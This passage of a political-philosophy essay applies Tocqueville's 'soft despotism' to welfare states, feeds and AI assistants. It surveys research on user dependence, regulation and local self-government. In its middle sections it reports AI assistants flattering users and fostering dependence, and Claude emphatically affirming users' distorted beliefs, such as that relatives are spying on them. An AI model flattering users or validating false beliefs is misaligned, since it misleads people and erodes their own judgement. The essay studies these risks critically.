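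Someone who has never run a meeting can still notice that hospital queues are getting longer and vote accordingly, though she may find it harder to judge which party's plan would shorten them. Tocqueville also predicted that a state with an elected head and an all-powerful administration would be "an ephemeral monster" that soon collapsed. He was wrong, because France had elected parliaments while appointed prefects ran its departments from the 1870s until 1982, apart from the Vichy years. His notes suggest he wanted to believe the prediction because his readers feared disorder more than servitude, and he thought that if despotism "led only to itself, it would perhaps be followed willingly".

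The premises about delegation and lost ability are the weakest of the six. Together they describe something that can happen to an equal society, but Tocqueville gives too little evidence that it usually does.

### What if people want a guardian?

If people would willingly follow a peaceful guardian, and live longer and more comfortably under it, it seems arrogant to call them servants. Many would also be freer in ways they care about. A widow with a state pension no longer has to please her brother-in-law, and a worker with public health insurance can leave a bad employer. Tocqueville doesn't discuss this in 2.4.6, although the University of Notre Dame Press essay notes that elsewhere he accepted that some government help for the poor was necessary and that free schools for their children might be desirable.

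A good reply is that people consent to each service but never to the combined effect. Paul Rahe (2009), a historian who wrote a book on soft despotism, made this point in an interview for National Review. He said that government help is always welcome when it comes, and that businessmen who argue against interference in the economy still want help in their own part of it. Villagers who let the department mend the swing, then the bus shelter, then the hall may never have meant to give up running the village.

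This reply fails against someone who understands the whole arrangement and still prefers it. Tocqueville could offer such a person only a different view of what life is for. In a draft from September 1837, quoted by Schleifer, he tells an imaginary opponent that he himself seeks "to live with dignity and honor", while the opponent seeks only to live.

### The Nordic test

Denmark and Sweden combine high social spending with high membership of voluntary organisations, which is evidence against the idea that generous states make people helpless. According to the OECD, public social spending in 2018 was about 28% of GDP in Denmark and 26% in Sweden, compared with 19% in the United States. In the European Values Study of 1999, more than nine in ten Swedes and more than eight in ten Danes belonged to at least one voluntary organisation, compared with about four in ten people in France.

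The Swedish figure overstates civic involvement because it counts the national church, which most Swedish babies joined automatically until 1996, and the trade unions, which give people a selfish reason to join by running unemployment insurance funds. Volunteering is stronger evidence. Repeated surveys by Ersta Sköndal University College in Stockholm between 1992 and 2019 found each time that about half of Swedish adults volunteered.

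France spent even more than Denmark, at 31% of GDP, so the size of the welfare state doesn't explain why the French join less, but who runs it might. Local and regional governments handle roughly two thirds of public spending in Denmark but only about a fifth in France. Some of the Danish money pays for benefits under national rules, but municipal councils also run schools, care homes and playgrounds, and a Dane who dislikes how they do it can stand for the council. That fits Tocqueville's view that administrative centralisation causes the harm. A comparison of a few countries can't prove it, and Denmark and France differ in many other ways.

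Tocqueville's defenders can also reply that temperance lodges, free churches and farmers' cooperatives flourished in Scandinavia before the welfare state, which may still depend on habits it didn't create. But Nordic governments have been spending heavily for about half a century, and anyone who expects those habits to fade should estimate when that will happen.

Sweden also raises a problem for Tocqueville's account of why people cooperate. The historians Henrik Berggren and Lars Trägårdh argue that the Swedish state has freed individuals from depending on relatives, neighbours and charity. On Tocqueville's theory, people who need each other so little should withdraw. Swedes volunteer anyway, which suggests that necessity is only one reason people cooperate.

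The Nordic evidence is enough to reject the claim that a generous state produces soft despotism by itself, but it does not refute the narrower claim that people lose something when a distant office runs what they could run themselves.

### A loss that nobody notices

That narrower claim becomes impossible to refute if we treat people's discontent as evidence that the guardian hasn't yet succeeded and their contentment as evidence that it has.

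In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek warned that central planning would probably lead to dictatorship. *Tocqueville, Hayek, and American Intellectual Conservatism* (Jividen, 2024) explains that critics later objected that several years of socialist government had not made Britain totalitarian. Hayek answered in a 1956 preface that the most important change was a slow one in the character of the people, citing a survey of young Britons and quoting Tocqueville on the tutelary power. This answer came close to making his warning impossible to disprove, because a slow change can always be said to be still under way. British voters later gave three election victories to Margaret Thatcher, who sold off state industries and council houses, which suggests that the state had not made them docile.

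But a loss that people don't notice can still show up in what they do. One way to test for it in a community is to see how people cope when the guardian fails or hands something back. A government could give a random half of its centrally managed villages the budget for their own playgrounds, then compare their results with those of villages that had always managed theirs. If they did as well within a year, the claim that people lose the ability to govern themselves would look false, at least for playgrounds. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial used much the same design when it took AI away from doctors, and it found no clear loss of skill.

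### The perfect guardian

Suppose a woman called Ruth has a guardian that always decides as she would have decided after thinking it over. It chooses her job, her dinner and her vote, and it writes the letter that ends a quarrel with her sister. By assumption, she can't complain about any single decision. Has she lost anything?

What Ruth "would" choose is ambiguous, because making decisions changes people. If she had chaired the playground committee for ten years, she might have become more patient and less sure of her opinions, and she would now choose differently. The guardian can match her perfectly only in choices that wouldn't have changed her. In other cases, it has to follow either the preferences she has now or the ones she would have developed. Following her current preferences keeps her as she is, which is what Tocqueville meant by perpetual childhood. If the guardian follows the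 others, it carries out the wishes of a woman who doesn't exist, and the real Ruth may not recognise them as her own.

Other people lose something too. Ruth's sister wanted her to decide to apologise, and the same words from a guardian don't show that she made that decision. The neighbours at a meeting want someone they can argue with and perhaps persuade. In any real case, Ruth would also need to check that the guardian was still getting her decisions right, and she would have to do so with judgement she no longer exercised.

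None of this applies to choosing an electricity tariff, which most people would be glad to avoid. Tocqueville went too far when he wrote in a draft that "All of man is in the will", since Ruth's affections and sense of humour are also a large part of who she is. But under the guardian she loses a part in the decisions that would have shaped her or tied her to other people. Someone who cares only about results could still accept the guardian, but he would have to say whether the results were good for the person Ruth would have become by making those decisions or the person she becomes without them.

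### The state alone, or the state and the market?

Political writers have used Tocqueville's argument against different targets. Hayek used it against central planning and the welfare state. According to Jividen, he took the title of *The Road to Serfdom* from Tocqueville's phrase about a new kind of servitude, though the original text mentions Tocqueville only a couple of times. In 1947 he wanted to call his new association of liberal thinkers the Acton-Tocqueville Society, but the members named it after Mont Pèlerin, where they were meeting. His main argument was that whoever controls the economic means must also decide which ends they serve. This argument is more about who holds power than about whether people keep the habit of using it. Hayek also accepted some elements of the welfare state.

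Rahe applies the argument to American government today, defining soft despotism as what happens when paternalistic state power grows and gradually undermines the spirit of self-government. In *Soft Despotism, Democracy's Drift*, Rahe, Ceaser and West (2009) call on Americans to stop the advance of the administrative state and reassert their dignity "as citizens rather than as clients and subjects". Acheson (2009), in a review that shares the book's title, found it jarring to use eighteenth- and nineteenth-century philosophers against the twenty-first-century welfare state.

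Tocqueville's text gives Rahe much support, since the shepherd in 2.4.6 is plainly a government. But in the next chapter Tocqueville calls it "both necessary and desirable" that a democratic people's government be active and powerful, and says the aim is to prevent it from abusing its strength, not to weaken it. He also wanted citizens to do together much of what officials did for them. Cutting a public service wouldn't achieve that if each household then had to buy the service for itself.

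The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin applied the argument to both the state and the market. Wolin (2003), in *Tocqueville between Two Worlds*, starts from the paradox that Tocqueville thought powerlessness marked the politics of an age full of new powers. VoegelinView's *Sheldon Wolin's Tocqueville Between Two Worlds at 20* lists these powers as science, the economy of the rising middle class and an increasingly rationalised state. In *Democracy Incorporated* (2008), Wolin argued that corporations and the state had come to manage politics jointly while citizens stayed passive. He called this "inverted totalitarianism", because earlier totalitarianism had mobilised people. Hess (2008), in *Book of the Week*, summarises the claim as Tocqueville's worst fears coming true in a way he had not envisaged.

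Wolin can cite the chapter on the manufacturing aristocracy for support, and Halikias likewise treats the market and the administration as two forms of impersonal domination. But Tocqueville expected the state to become the master of industry rather than its partner. He also counted commercial companies among the bodies strong enough to defend citizens against the government, and he never imagines a company as the guardian in 2.4.6.

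The evidence doesn't settle the dispute between Rahe and Wolin. The decline of associations in the United States, which spends less on welfare than Denmark or Sweden, is hard for Rahe to explain. Wolin can explain it by blaming both government and business, but that explanation could fit almost anything. Tocqueville worried that people would let someone else provide and decide for them until they were out of practice, and this could happen whether they relied on a government or a company. Voters could resist a government by dismissing it, though they can't easily leave it, and customers could resist a company by leaving, though they have no vote on who runs it.

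## Whether technology companies and AI assistants can be a tutelary power

The guardian Tocqueville describes in 2.4.6 is a government with officials in every village. A technology company has no such officials and can't pass laws, but it may know more about how someone spends his evenings than any official did. A feed has few of the guardian's features, but an AI assistant has rather more.

### A feed as guardian

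A feed is minute in Tocqueville's sense because it determines what a user sees next, hundreds of times in an evening. It is also mild, since nobody has to open the app.

The other features fit a feed badly. A provident guardian foresees what people need, whereas a feed's ranking predicts what they will click on, whether or not they need it. A feed is regular only in the sense that it never stops. Each user gets a different selection, and the company can change the ranking overnight without telling anyone. A feed is not absolute, because it has no power over a user's job, doctor or children's school. The guardian also wants people to be content, while the ranking on X sometimes favours posts that annoy users.

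Above all, a feed mostly leaves people's decisions to them. Someone who scrolls for three hours still has to work out for himself whether to change jobs. The feed is closer to the "petty and paltry pleasures" of Tocqueville's isolated citizens than to the power that stands over them and manages their affairs, though it might make people easier to govern.

### An assistant as guardian

An AI assistant can manage many of a person's everyday affairs. Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, describes a clever friend who uses ChatGPT for hours every day. He asks it where to eat, what to write to women on dating apps and, each morning, what to do. He does this because the advice is good. ChatGPT has a lot of information about him by now, and it finds better restaurants than he does.

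An assistant used like this is as minute as a feed and covers far more of life. It is mild to the point of flattery. It is less provident than Tocqueville's guardian, which acts without being asked, but that difference shrinks when an assistant remembers past conversations or carries out tasks as an agent.

Perpetual childhood is the feature of Tocqueville's tutelary power that best fits AI assistants. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compares assistants with a mentor whose student keeps bringing coding problems. Eventually the mentor stops solving them and talks to the student about how to learn, while assistants usually keep giving complete answers. But a user can ask for a hint instead, whereas Tocqueville's villagers had no way to ask the department to teach them to mend a swing.

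An assistant differs most from Tocqueville's tutelary power in that its power isn't absolute. The department could stop the parents from putting up a climbing frame, but a company that offers to run someone's whole life can't forbid him to run it himself.

### Competition, profit and the freedom to leave

Technology companies and AI assistants lack the legal power to stop people from doing things for themselves, which Tocqueville's guardian needs. This is a bigger difference than their lack of police, since the guardian seldom uses force either. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, argues that autocratic leaders and generative AI both make people deferential and passive. She may be right about the passivity, but the autocrats she describes use threats, whereas nobody is punished for ignoring an assistant's advice. This would change if an employer or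 a welfare office dealt only with people who used a particular assistant.

Users can also choose between several companies, whereas a village has only one government. If they switched, they would lose the old assistant's knowledge of them, which might discourage them from leaving. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested part of this idea. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered nothing, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, by about the same amount.

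If repeated use creates the bond, a rival's assistant could presumably create the same one within a week. But the people whose chatbot remembered them did reveal more about themselves over time, and five days is too short to rule out a stronger attachment later. An assistant that also runs someone's calendar, email and bank account would be harder to leave for practical reasons.

By the end of the trial, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. But they had all talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have felt without one.

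Companies that seek profit rather than rule could still become a tutelary power, because competition protects users from faults they notice and dislike but won't do much about a guardian they enjoy. These companies would sell a tool that made people more capable if people preferred to buy one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to repair the conflict, yet they trusted that AI more and were more likely to return to it.

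Tocqueville thought the worst democratic despotism would put all power in the hands of "an irresponsible person or body of persons", meaning one that answered to nobody. Company directors answer to shareholders and courts, but their users can't vote them out. Yet an assistant's user can more easily imagine that he is obeying himself than Tocqueville's voter could, because he asked the question. He may therefore feel freer than someone under an elected guardian while having less say over how the guardian works.

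A company can be something like a tutelary power over a person who lets its AI assistant run his life. It would need a near monopoly or a government's help to have such power over a whole people.

### McCord's argument about the first move

Brendan McCord worries less about the company than about what happens in the user's head. McCord, in *AI*, an earlier paper, accepts that people advance civilisation by handing mental work to habits and tools, but warns that this can also make them dependent and blind to alternatives. His 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute, *Greatness and the Machine*, turns the warning into an argument, which runs roughly like this:

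1. To be the author of a judgement, a person has to frame the question, weigh what matters and own the conclusion. McCord calls the capacity to do this autonomy.
2. People acquire and keep autonomy only by exercising it.
3. An AI assistant can make the first move, posing the question and drafting an answer before the user has begun to think.
4. This is so convenient, and feels so much like one's own thinking, that people come to rely on it by default.
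5. They can then get more done than ever while authoring fewer of their judgements.

McCord calls getting things done agency, and his point is that it can rise while autonomy falls, as it does for his journalist, Elena.

The steps about the first move and the default are the easiest to doubt. Someone who writes an essay and then asks an assistant to attack it has made the first move, and may think harder as a result. Whether most people work like that or like Elena is an empirical question. McCord adds that today's best users learned to read and argue before these tools existed, so the damage may not show yet. That is possible, and could be tested in ten years or so, but for now it also allows the argument to be made without evidence of much damage.

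He also thinks that greatness is autonomy exercised to the full, and takes an example from the end of Tocqueville's 1835 volume. An American captain sails from Boston to China to buy tea. He is away for almost two years, lives on brackish water and salt meat, and touches land only once, so that he can sell tea for a penny a pound less than the English. The captain is impressive, but he is an odd model of autonomy because competition set his goal. He was daring in how he pursued it, which by McCord's own definitions looks more like agency.

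McCord raises the objection that teachers, parents and traditions also shape our questions before we form our own. Everyone relies on such influences, and a child who learns from her father how to argue hasn't lost her autonomy to him. McCord replies that these influences differ from a tutelary power in their purpose. A good teacher sets questions to prepare the pupil to set her own, while a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever.

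This reply is right about good teachers, but it doesn't prove as much as he wants. Many traditions have never been meant to make anyone independent, and a dentist is content for her patients to need her for life. People also use the same assistant as a tutor one day and a ghostwriter the next, so its purpose depends partly on the user. It would be safer to judge the tool by whether people can do more on their own after a year of using it.

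McCord calls it a mistake to focus on who owns and regulates the models, because he thinks Tocqueville wanted to spread power through habits rather than divide it by law. But in volume 2, part 4, chapter 7, Tocqueville relies heavily on courts and a free press, and his remark about power in unaccountable hands is clearly about ownership.

### Companies that sell predictions

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, formerly of Harvard Business School, argues that firms such as Google and Facebook collect far more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers. Influencing people's behaviour is the surest way to make the predictions come true, so the companies have a commercial reason to steer people as well as watch them.

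One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players through real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Players enjoyed themselves while the game led them to businesses that had paid for this, including McDonald's in Japan.

Zuboff calls the power of technology companies "instrumentarian power" and distinguishes it from totalitarianism, since the companies don't need people to believe anything as long as people's behavior is profitable. This power is as mild as that of Tocqueville's guardian, but it doesn't look after anyone. Tocqueville's manufacturing aristocracy is a closer match, because the factory owners also wanted to use people rather than govern them.

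How worrying this is depends on how well the steering works. The writer Cory Doctorow objected in 2020 that Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk at face value, and that their power comes from monopoly more than from any ability to control minds. Tailoring political messages to each person has only a weak effect, which supports him. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, found no significant gain from it in any of three earlier studies. But these results don't refute Zuboff, because it is surely easier to get a player to walk past a restaurant than to change his politics.

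### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every assistant did exactly what its user asked. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems run without people.

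Firms need workers, whose wages give other firms a reason to make what workers want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and those who serve might refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that keep using people will lose out to those that don't. The firms and governments that remain will have less reason to keep the population educated, prosperous or content.

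The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income, need little tax from their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues also explain that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, might backfire because people would depend on the government just when it had stopped depending on them.

Gradual disempowerment is almost the reverse of soft despotism. Tocqueville's guardian works hard for its people's happiness and leaves them unable to act for themselves. In gradual disempowerment, people may be as able as ever, but institutions lose their reasons to take notice of them. Tocqueville compares the government to a shepherd and the nation to a flock of "timid and industrious animals", so the government he describes still has a use for its people. The two dangers could reinforce each other,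 because a people who had forgotten how to act together would struggle to resist a state that no longer needed them.

Retired people are a problem for the argument. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, but governments protect their pensions because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only as long as people still staff the courts and the army. That is a fair point about a fully automated state, but it is weaker if the state is only partly automated. Norway is another problem, because it has been a major oil producer since the 1970s and has stayed thoroughly democratic. It was already a democracy with strong local government when it found the oil, which suggests that the mores Tocqueville valued can outlast the dependence on citizens that Kulveit and colleagues consider essential.

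*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far. It is less certain that institutions will let AI do nearly all work once it can, including parliaments and courts, where the people who would lose their jobs also make the rules.

### Help against experts, firms and politicians

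In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI instead shifts power toward ordinary people. Laypeople have always been at a disadvantage with doctors and lawyers, customers with companies, and voters with politicians, largely because the other side knew more. Page argues that AI reduces this disadvantage by making knowledge easy to get and spreading it fairly equally.

Page suggests that a voter could have an AI agent check a minister's claim against the evidence and the minister's statements from two years ago. Ministers who expected this might make fewer dubious claims. He also cites *Operação Serenata de Amor*, a project launched by activists in Brazil in 2016, whose software, Rosie, searched the expenses of members of parliament for suspicious claims and published them. In another of his examples, an experiment with about 3,000 people, using AI to research political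 questions improved participants' knowledge. The gain was about the same as from an ordinary internet search, so the experiment is stronger evidence that AI informs people than that it changes the balance of power.

Page's conditions are that assistants serve the interests of the individual user, and that competition and transparency keep the companies from slanting what the assistants say. He also describes a bad outcome, based on East Germany, that would be despotism of the old, hard kind. The country's secret police, the Stasi, needed about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants, while AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

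Even if Page's conditions hold, people may gain power over many small superiors by depending on one large service. Tocqueville knew this pattern from French history, in which the kings freed commoners from the nobles by taking over the nobles' powers. Such dependence can be worthwhile, as it was for Black voters in Mississippi when federal examiners replaced the county registrar. A patient who understands her test results for the first time also benefits, and it would be perverse to tell her that she is now in tutelage to a software company. But the benefit is safest if she can also get a second opinion elsewhere.

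### One and a half million conversations

The largest study of how far people hand over their judgement comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements aren't authentically his own, or his actions don't match his values. Since they could rarely tell someone's real values from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

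Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the user already suspected something, such as that relatives were spying on him, and Claude emphatically agreed. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer still. But moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, compared with under 1% of those on software.

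Some people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few came back to say they regretted it, and one summary quotes the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations. They regard this figure as a minimum, because people who regret a message don't usually return to tell the chatbot.

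In a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated, the risky ones, those with moderate or severe potential, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. The rate of risky exchanges in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possible reason is that different people were leaving ratings.

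The study has limits. It covers one company's assistant, looks at each conversation alone, and relies on a classifier that its makers tested leniently, counting how often it came within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale. More important here, it doesn't measure what Tocqueville feared. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, and say that losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. On this definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered, and neither is Ruth, whose perfect guardian always chooses as she would have chosen.

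The low rates are therefore reassuring about delusion and manipulation, but they are little evidence about tutelage, because someone who asks an assistant forty sensible questions a day and gets good answers would hardly appear in these figures.

### Experiments on handing over judgement

Experiments can test capacities more directly. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes offloading, such as using a calculator for a sum, from "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's judgement as their own with hardly any scrutiny. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set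 to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

People consulted the chatbot on more than half the questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people without AI answered about 46% of the questions correctly. People with AI got 71% right when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had given them wrong answers. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

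Trusting the chatbot wasn't foolish, though, because ordinary assistants are good at such puzzles and nobody had warned the participants about the sabotage. A later experiment tried to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool by using a model that was usually wrong on the questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people with access to the model got 9% right, compared with 27% for those without. Only 3% were willing to say they didn't know, compared with 44% without AI. This doesn't quite rule out sensible trust, because people may have expected this model to be as good as the ones they normally use. But the drop in willingness to say "I don't know" is striking, because people usually begin their own inquiry by admitting ignorance.

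Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. A bad reason may be easier to spot than a wrong number.

Liu and colleagues ran experiments to test how people perform after losing access to AI. In one, people solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems. The people who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems, which removed people who were weak at fractions from the group without AI but not those who had done well with the chatbot's help.

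They fixed this in a second experiment by testing people beforehand. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and people without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping might have been due to chance. The 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, solving 65%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to begin with.

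All this happened within about 15 minutes and participants earned nothing for right answers, so some may just have been annoyed at losing the chatbot. The results fit the mixed evidence on skill loss at work, which tends to affect people who let AI do a task rather than those who use it to understand the task. They don't show that anyone permanently loses the ability to judge.

### A restaurant, a treatment and a vote

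Useful delegation and tutelage can look the same from outside, since in both cases someone asks what to do and then does as he is told. A man might ask an AI assistant where to have dinner, how to treat his cancer and whom to vote for.

Dinner is the easy case because Owen knows what he likes, will find out that evening whether the advice was good, and a bad meal does him little harm. He has delegated the search but still judges for himself. Tocqueville's warning about small affairs would apply only if Owen asked about everything, even whether to go out at all, or if the assistant also settled what he and his friends would otherwise have argued over.

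Treatment is a harder case, because Owen can't check the medicine himself. Say he has early prostate cancer and can choose surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. In a large British trial, about 3% of men with this condition had died of it after 15 years, with little difference between the three options. Surgery left more men with leaking urine and sexual problems, while the cancer spread in more of those who began with monitoring. An assistant can explain all this and help him question the surgeon, which is the kind of help Page has in mind. But nobody can work out from medical knowledge alone how much Owen would mind each outcome. If he asks the assistant to decide and can't tell his wife why he chose surgery, he has handed over a judgment that only he could make. He might still reasonably do so if he were frightened and exhausted, as patients have always done with doctors they trust.

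A vote differs from both because Owen will never find out whether his vote made things better, so he can't learn from experience that the advice was bad. His vote is also his share of control over those who govern him, and if millions of people voted as one company's assistant advised, the company would hold that control instead. He can still delegate a lot of the work. Since 2002 a German public agency has run the Wahl-O-Mat, a website where people respond to a few dozen policy statements and mark the ones that matter most to them. The site then shows how closely each party agrees with them and the reasons each party gives. An assistant could do the same in more depth. But if Owen only asks it whom to vote for, he won't be able to defend his choice to a neighbour who disagrees, or tell when his party has let him down.

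## Remedies: local self-government, formal procedures and the design of tools

Tocqueville thought people like Owen needed institutions that made them use their judgement, because he did not expect willpower alone to preserve it. They also needed institutions that gave them recourse when the government wronged them. He describes most of these safeguards in 2.4.7, beginning with how the nobility had protected liberty, largely by accident. Nobles ran much of the local administration by right of birth, so a king couldn't simply dismiss them, and a man in trouble usually had a patron or a class to support him. Tocqueville neither wanted to restore aristocracy nor thought anyone could, so he looked for democratic substitutes.

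### Substitutes for a nobility

Tocqueville wanted to give part of the nobles' former share of the administration to elected local bodies "temporarily composed of private citizens". He argued that election could make an official at least as independent of the central government as hereditary rank had, since a minister can't remove someone the voters chose. He wanted associations to take the place of powerful nobles. A large company or a learned society has enough money and knowledge that a government can't quietly crush it, and when it defends its own rights it protects other people's too.

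A free press, courts, formal procedures and individual rights help people who stand alone. An isolated man wronged by the government can still appeal to the whole nation in print, which is why Tocqueville calls the press "the chiefest democratic instrument of freedom". Courts must hear anyone who brings a complaint, however humble, and they are used to examining small, particular matters, so they are suited to resisting a government that meddles in them.

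Forms are procedures, such as notice of a decision or a hearing before it, that slow the strong and give the weak time to respond. Tocqueville thought democratic peoples needed forms more than others but respected them less, because people in a hurry find any delay exasperating. Individual rights also need protection, because people respect rights that are old or important, and most private rights in a democracy are recent and small. Officials therefore override them without much remorse.

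A newspaper or a court can protect someone who has never attended a public meeting, but this won't make him any better at governing himself. Tocqueville relied on associations, town government and juries to give citizens that practice.

### The town and the jury

Tocqueville wrote that town meetings are to liberty "what primary schools are to science". A New England town had two or three thousand inhabitants and, by his count in 1.1.5, nineteen main offices. Anyone who refused to serve in an office paid a fine. The selectmen, whom voters elected every year, carried out what the town had agreed, but they needed a meeting for anything new. If they wanted a school, they had to call the voters together and explain why the town needed it, what it would cost and where it would stand. The meeting then settled the plan, the site and the tax. Ten property owners could also demand a meeting.

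In 1.2.8 Tocqueville describes the jury as a free school that is always open. Twelve people have to attend to someone else's quarrel and judge it, knowing that others may one day judge them. He values civil juries most, because anyone can imagine being in a lawsuit over a debt, whereas few people expect to stand trial for a crime. The judge guides the jurors by explaining the law but leaves the decision to them. Tocqueville is certain that juries are good for the jurors, but admits he doesn't know whether they are good for the people in the lawsuit.

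John Gastil and colleagues tested part of Tocqueville's argument about juries in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010) by matching American court records with voting records. People who had seldom voted became more likely to vote after deliberating in a criminal trial. Civil juries had no such general effect, which counts against Tocqueville's view that they educate citizens more than criminal juries do. Juries also reach few people today, since fewer than one in a hundred federal civil cases ends in a jury trial.

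### A township and a data centre

American townships still make decisions about land use, and AI has given them more to make. In October 2026 officials of Delhi Township, south of Lansing in Michigan, learned that developers were exploring a large data centre there. *Delhi Township trustees to vote on opposing new data center* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the news caught them off guard and they called a special meeting. Within days they had urged the developers to "cease all efforts", according to *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026). Gary Dorris, whose company had proposed the project, questioned the outcry the day after the meeting. *Data center plans unclear after Delhi Township meeting goes against proposal* (Ellis, 2026) described his plans as unclear at that point.

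Two weeks earlier, officials in another Michigan township had approved the final site plan for a Google data centre near Detroit's airport (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*). So people in a township can still say yes or no to a very large company, a power the villagers did not have over the department that mended their swing.

Delhi's officials, though, refused within days, before talks had begun, so people learned little from the process. Working through a site plan makes people settle details such as noise, traffic and drainage. The officials may still have been wise to refuse early, because a developer with good lawyers gains from every month a small township spends negotiating. But they issued only a request, and Michigan law also stops a township from zoning out a lawful land use altogether if there is a demonstrated need for it and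 a suitable site.

Many more people had a say on 3 November, when voters in ten states decided some forty local measures on data centres (41, by a count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In Chouteau Township, Illinois, 83% voted against data centres, as did nearly 80% in an advisory vote in Joliet. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills and local control among the voters' main concerns.

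These votes count against the idea that Americans have become too passive to care about local affairs. They also show how local decisions can add up to a national policy that nobody debated at the national level. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Each township bears the noise of its own data centre, while the benefits go mostly to people elsewhere, so townships will probably refuse data centres too often. Tocqueville's distinction between national and local affairs doesn't settle such a case, because a data centre is both a national and a local affair.

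A township also has no power over the AI that runs in a data center. Residents of Joliet can block a data center and still use an AI assistant that runs elsewhere, and the rules for that assistant have to come from a state or the federal government.

### Who makes the rules for AI

President Trump wants AI rules to come from Washington. In November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes, and a month later he issued an executive order to that end, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave the states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.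 By June states were still increasingly passing their own AI laws, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports.

Congress has considered several ways to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The Institute for Law & AI thought that Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a similar bill with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on audits and incident reporting for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported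 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws.

None of these had become law by the November elections, in which the Democrats won both houses. A month earlier, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had described Democrats' fears that Republicans would push a bill through before the new Congress met, though the Senate bill seemed a long way from a deal. Hashim now considers strong federal legislation much more likely. Such legislation could still override the states, since a Democrat co-sponsored both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act.

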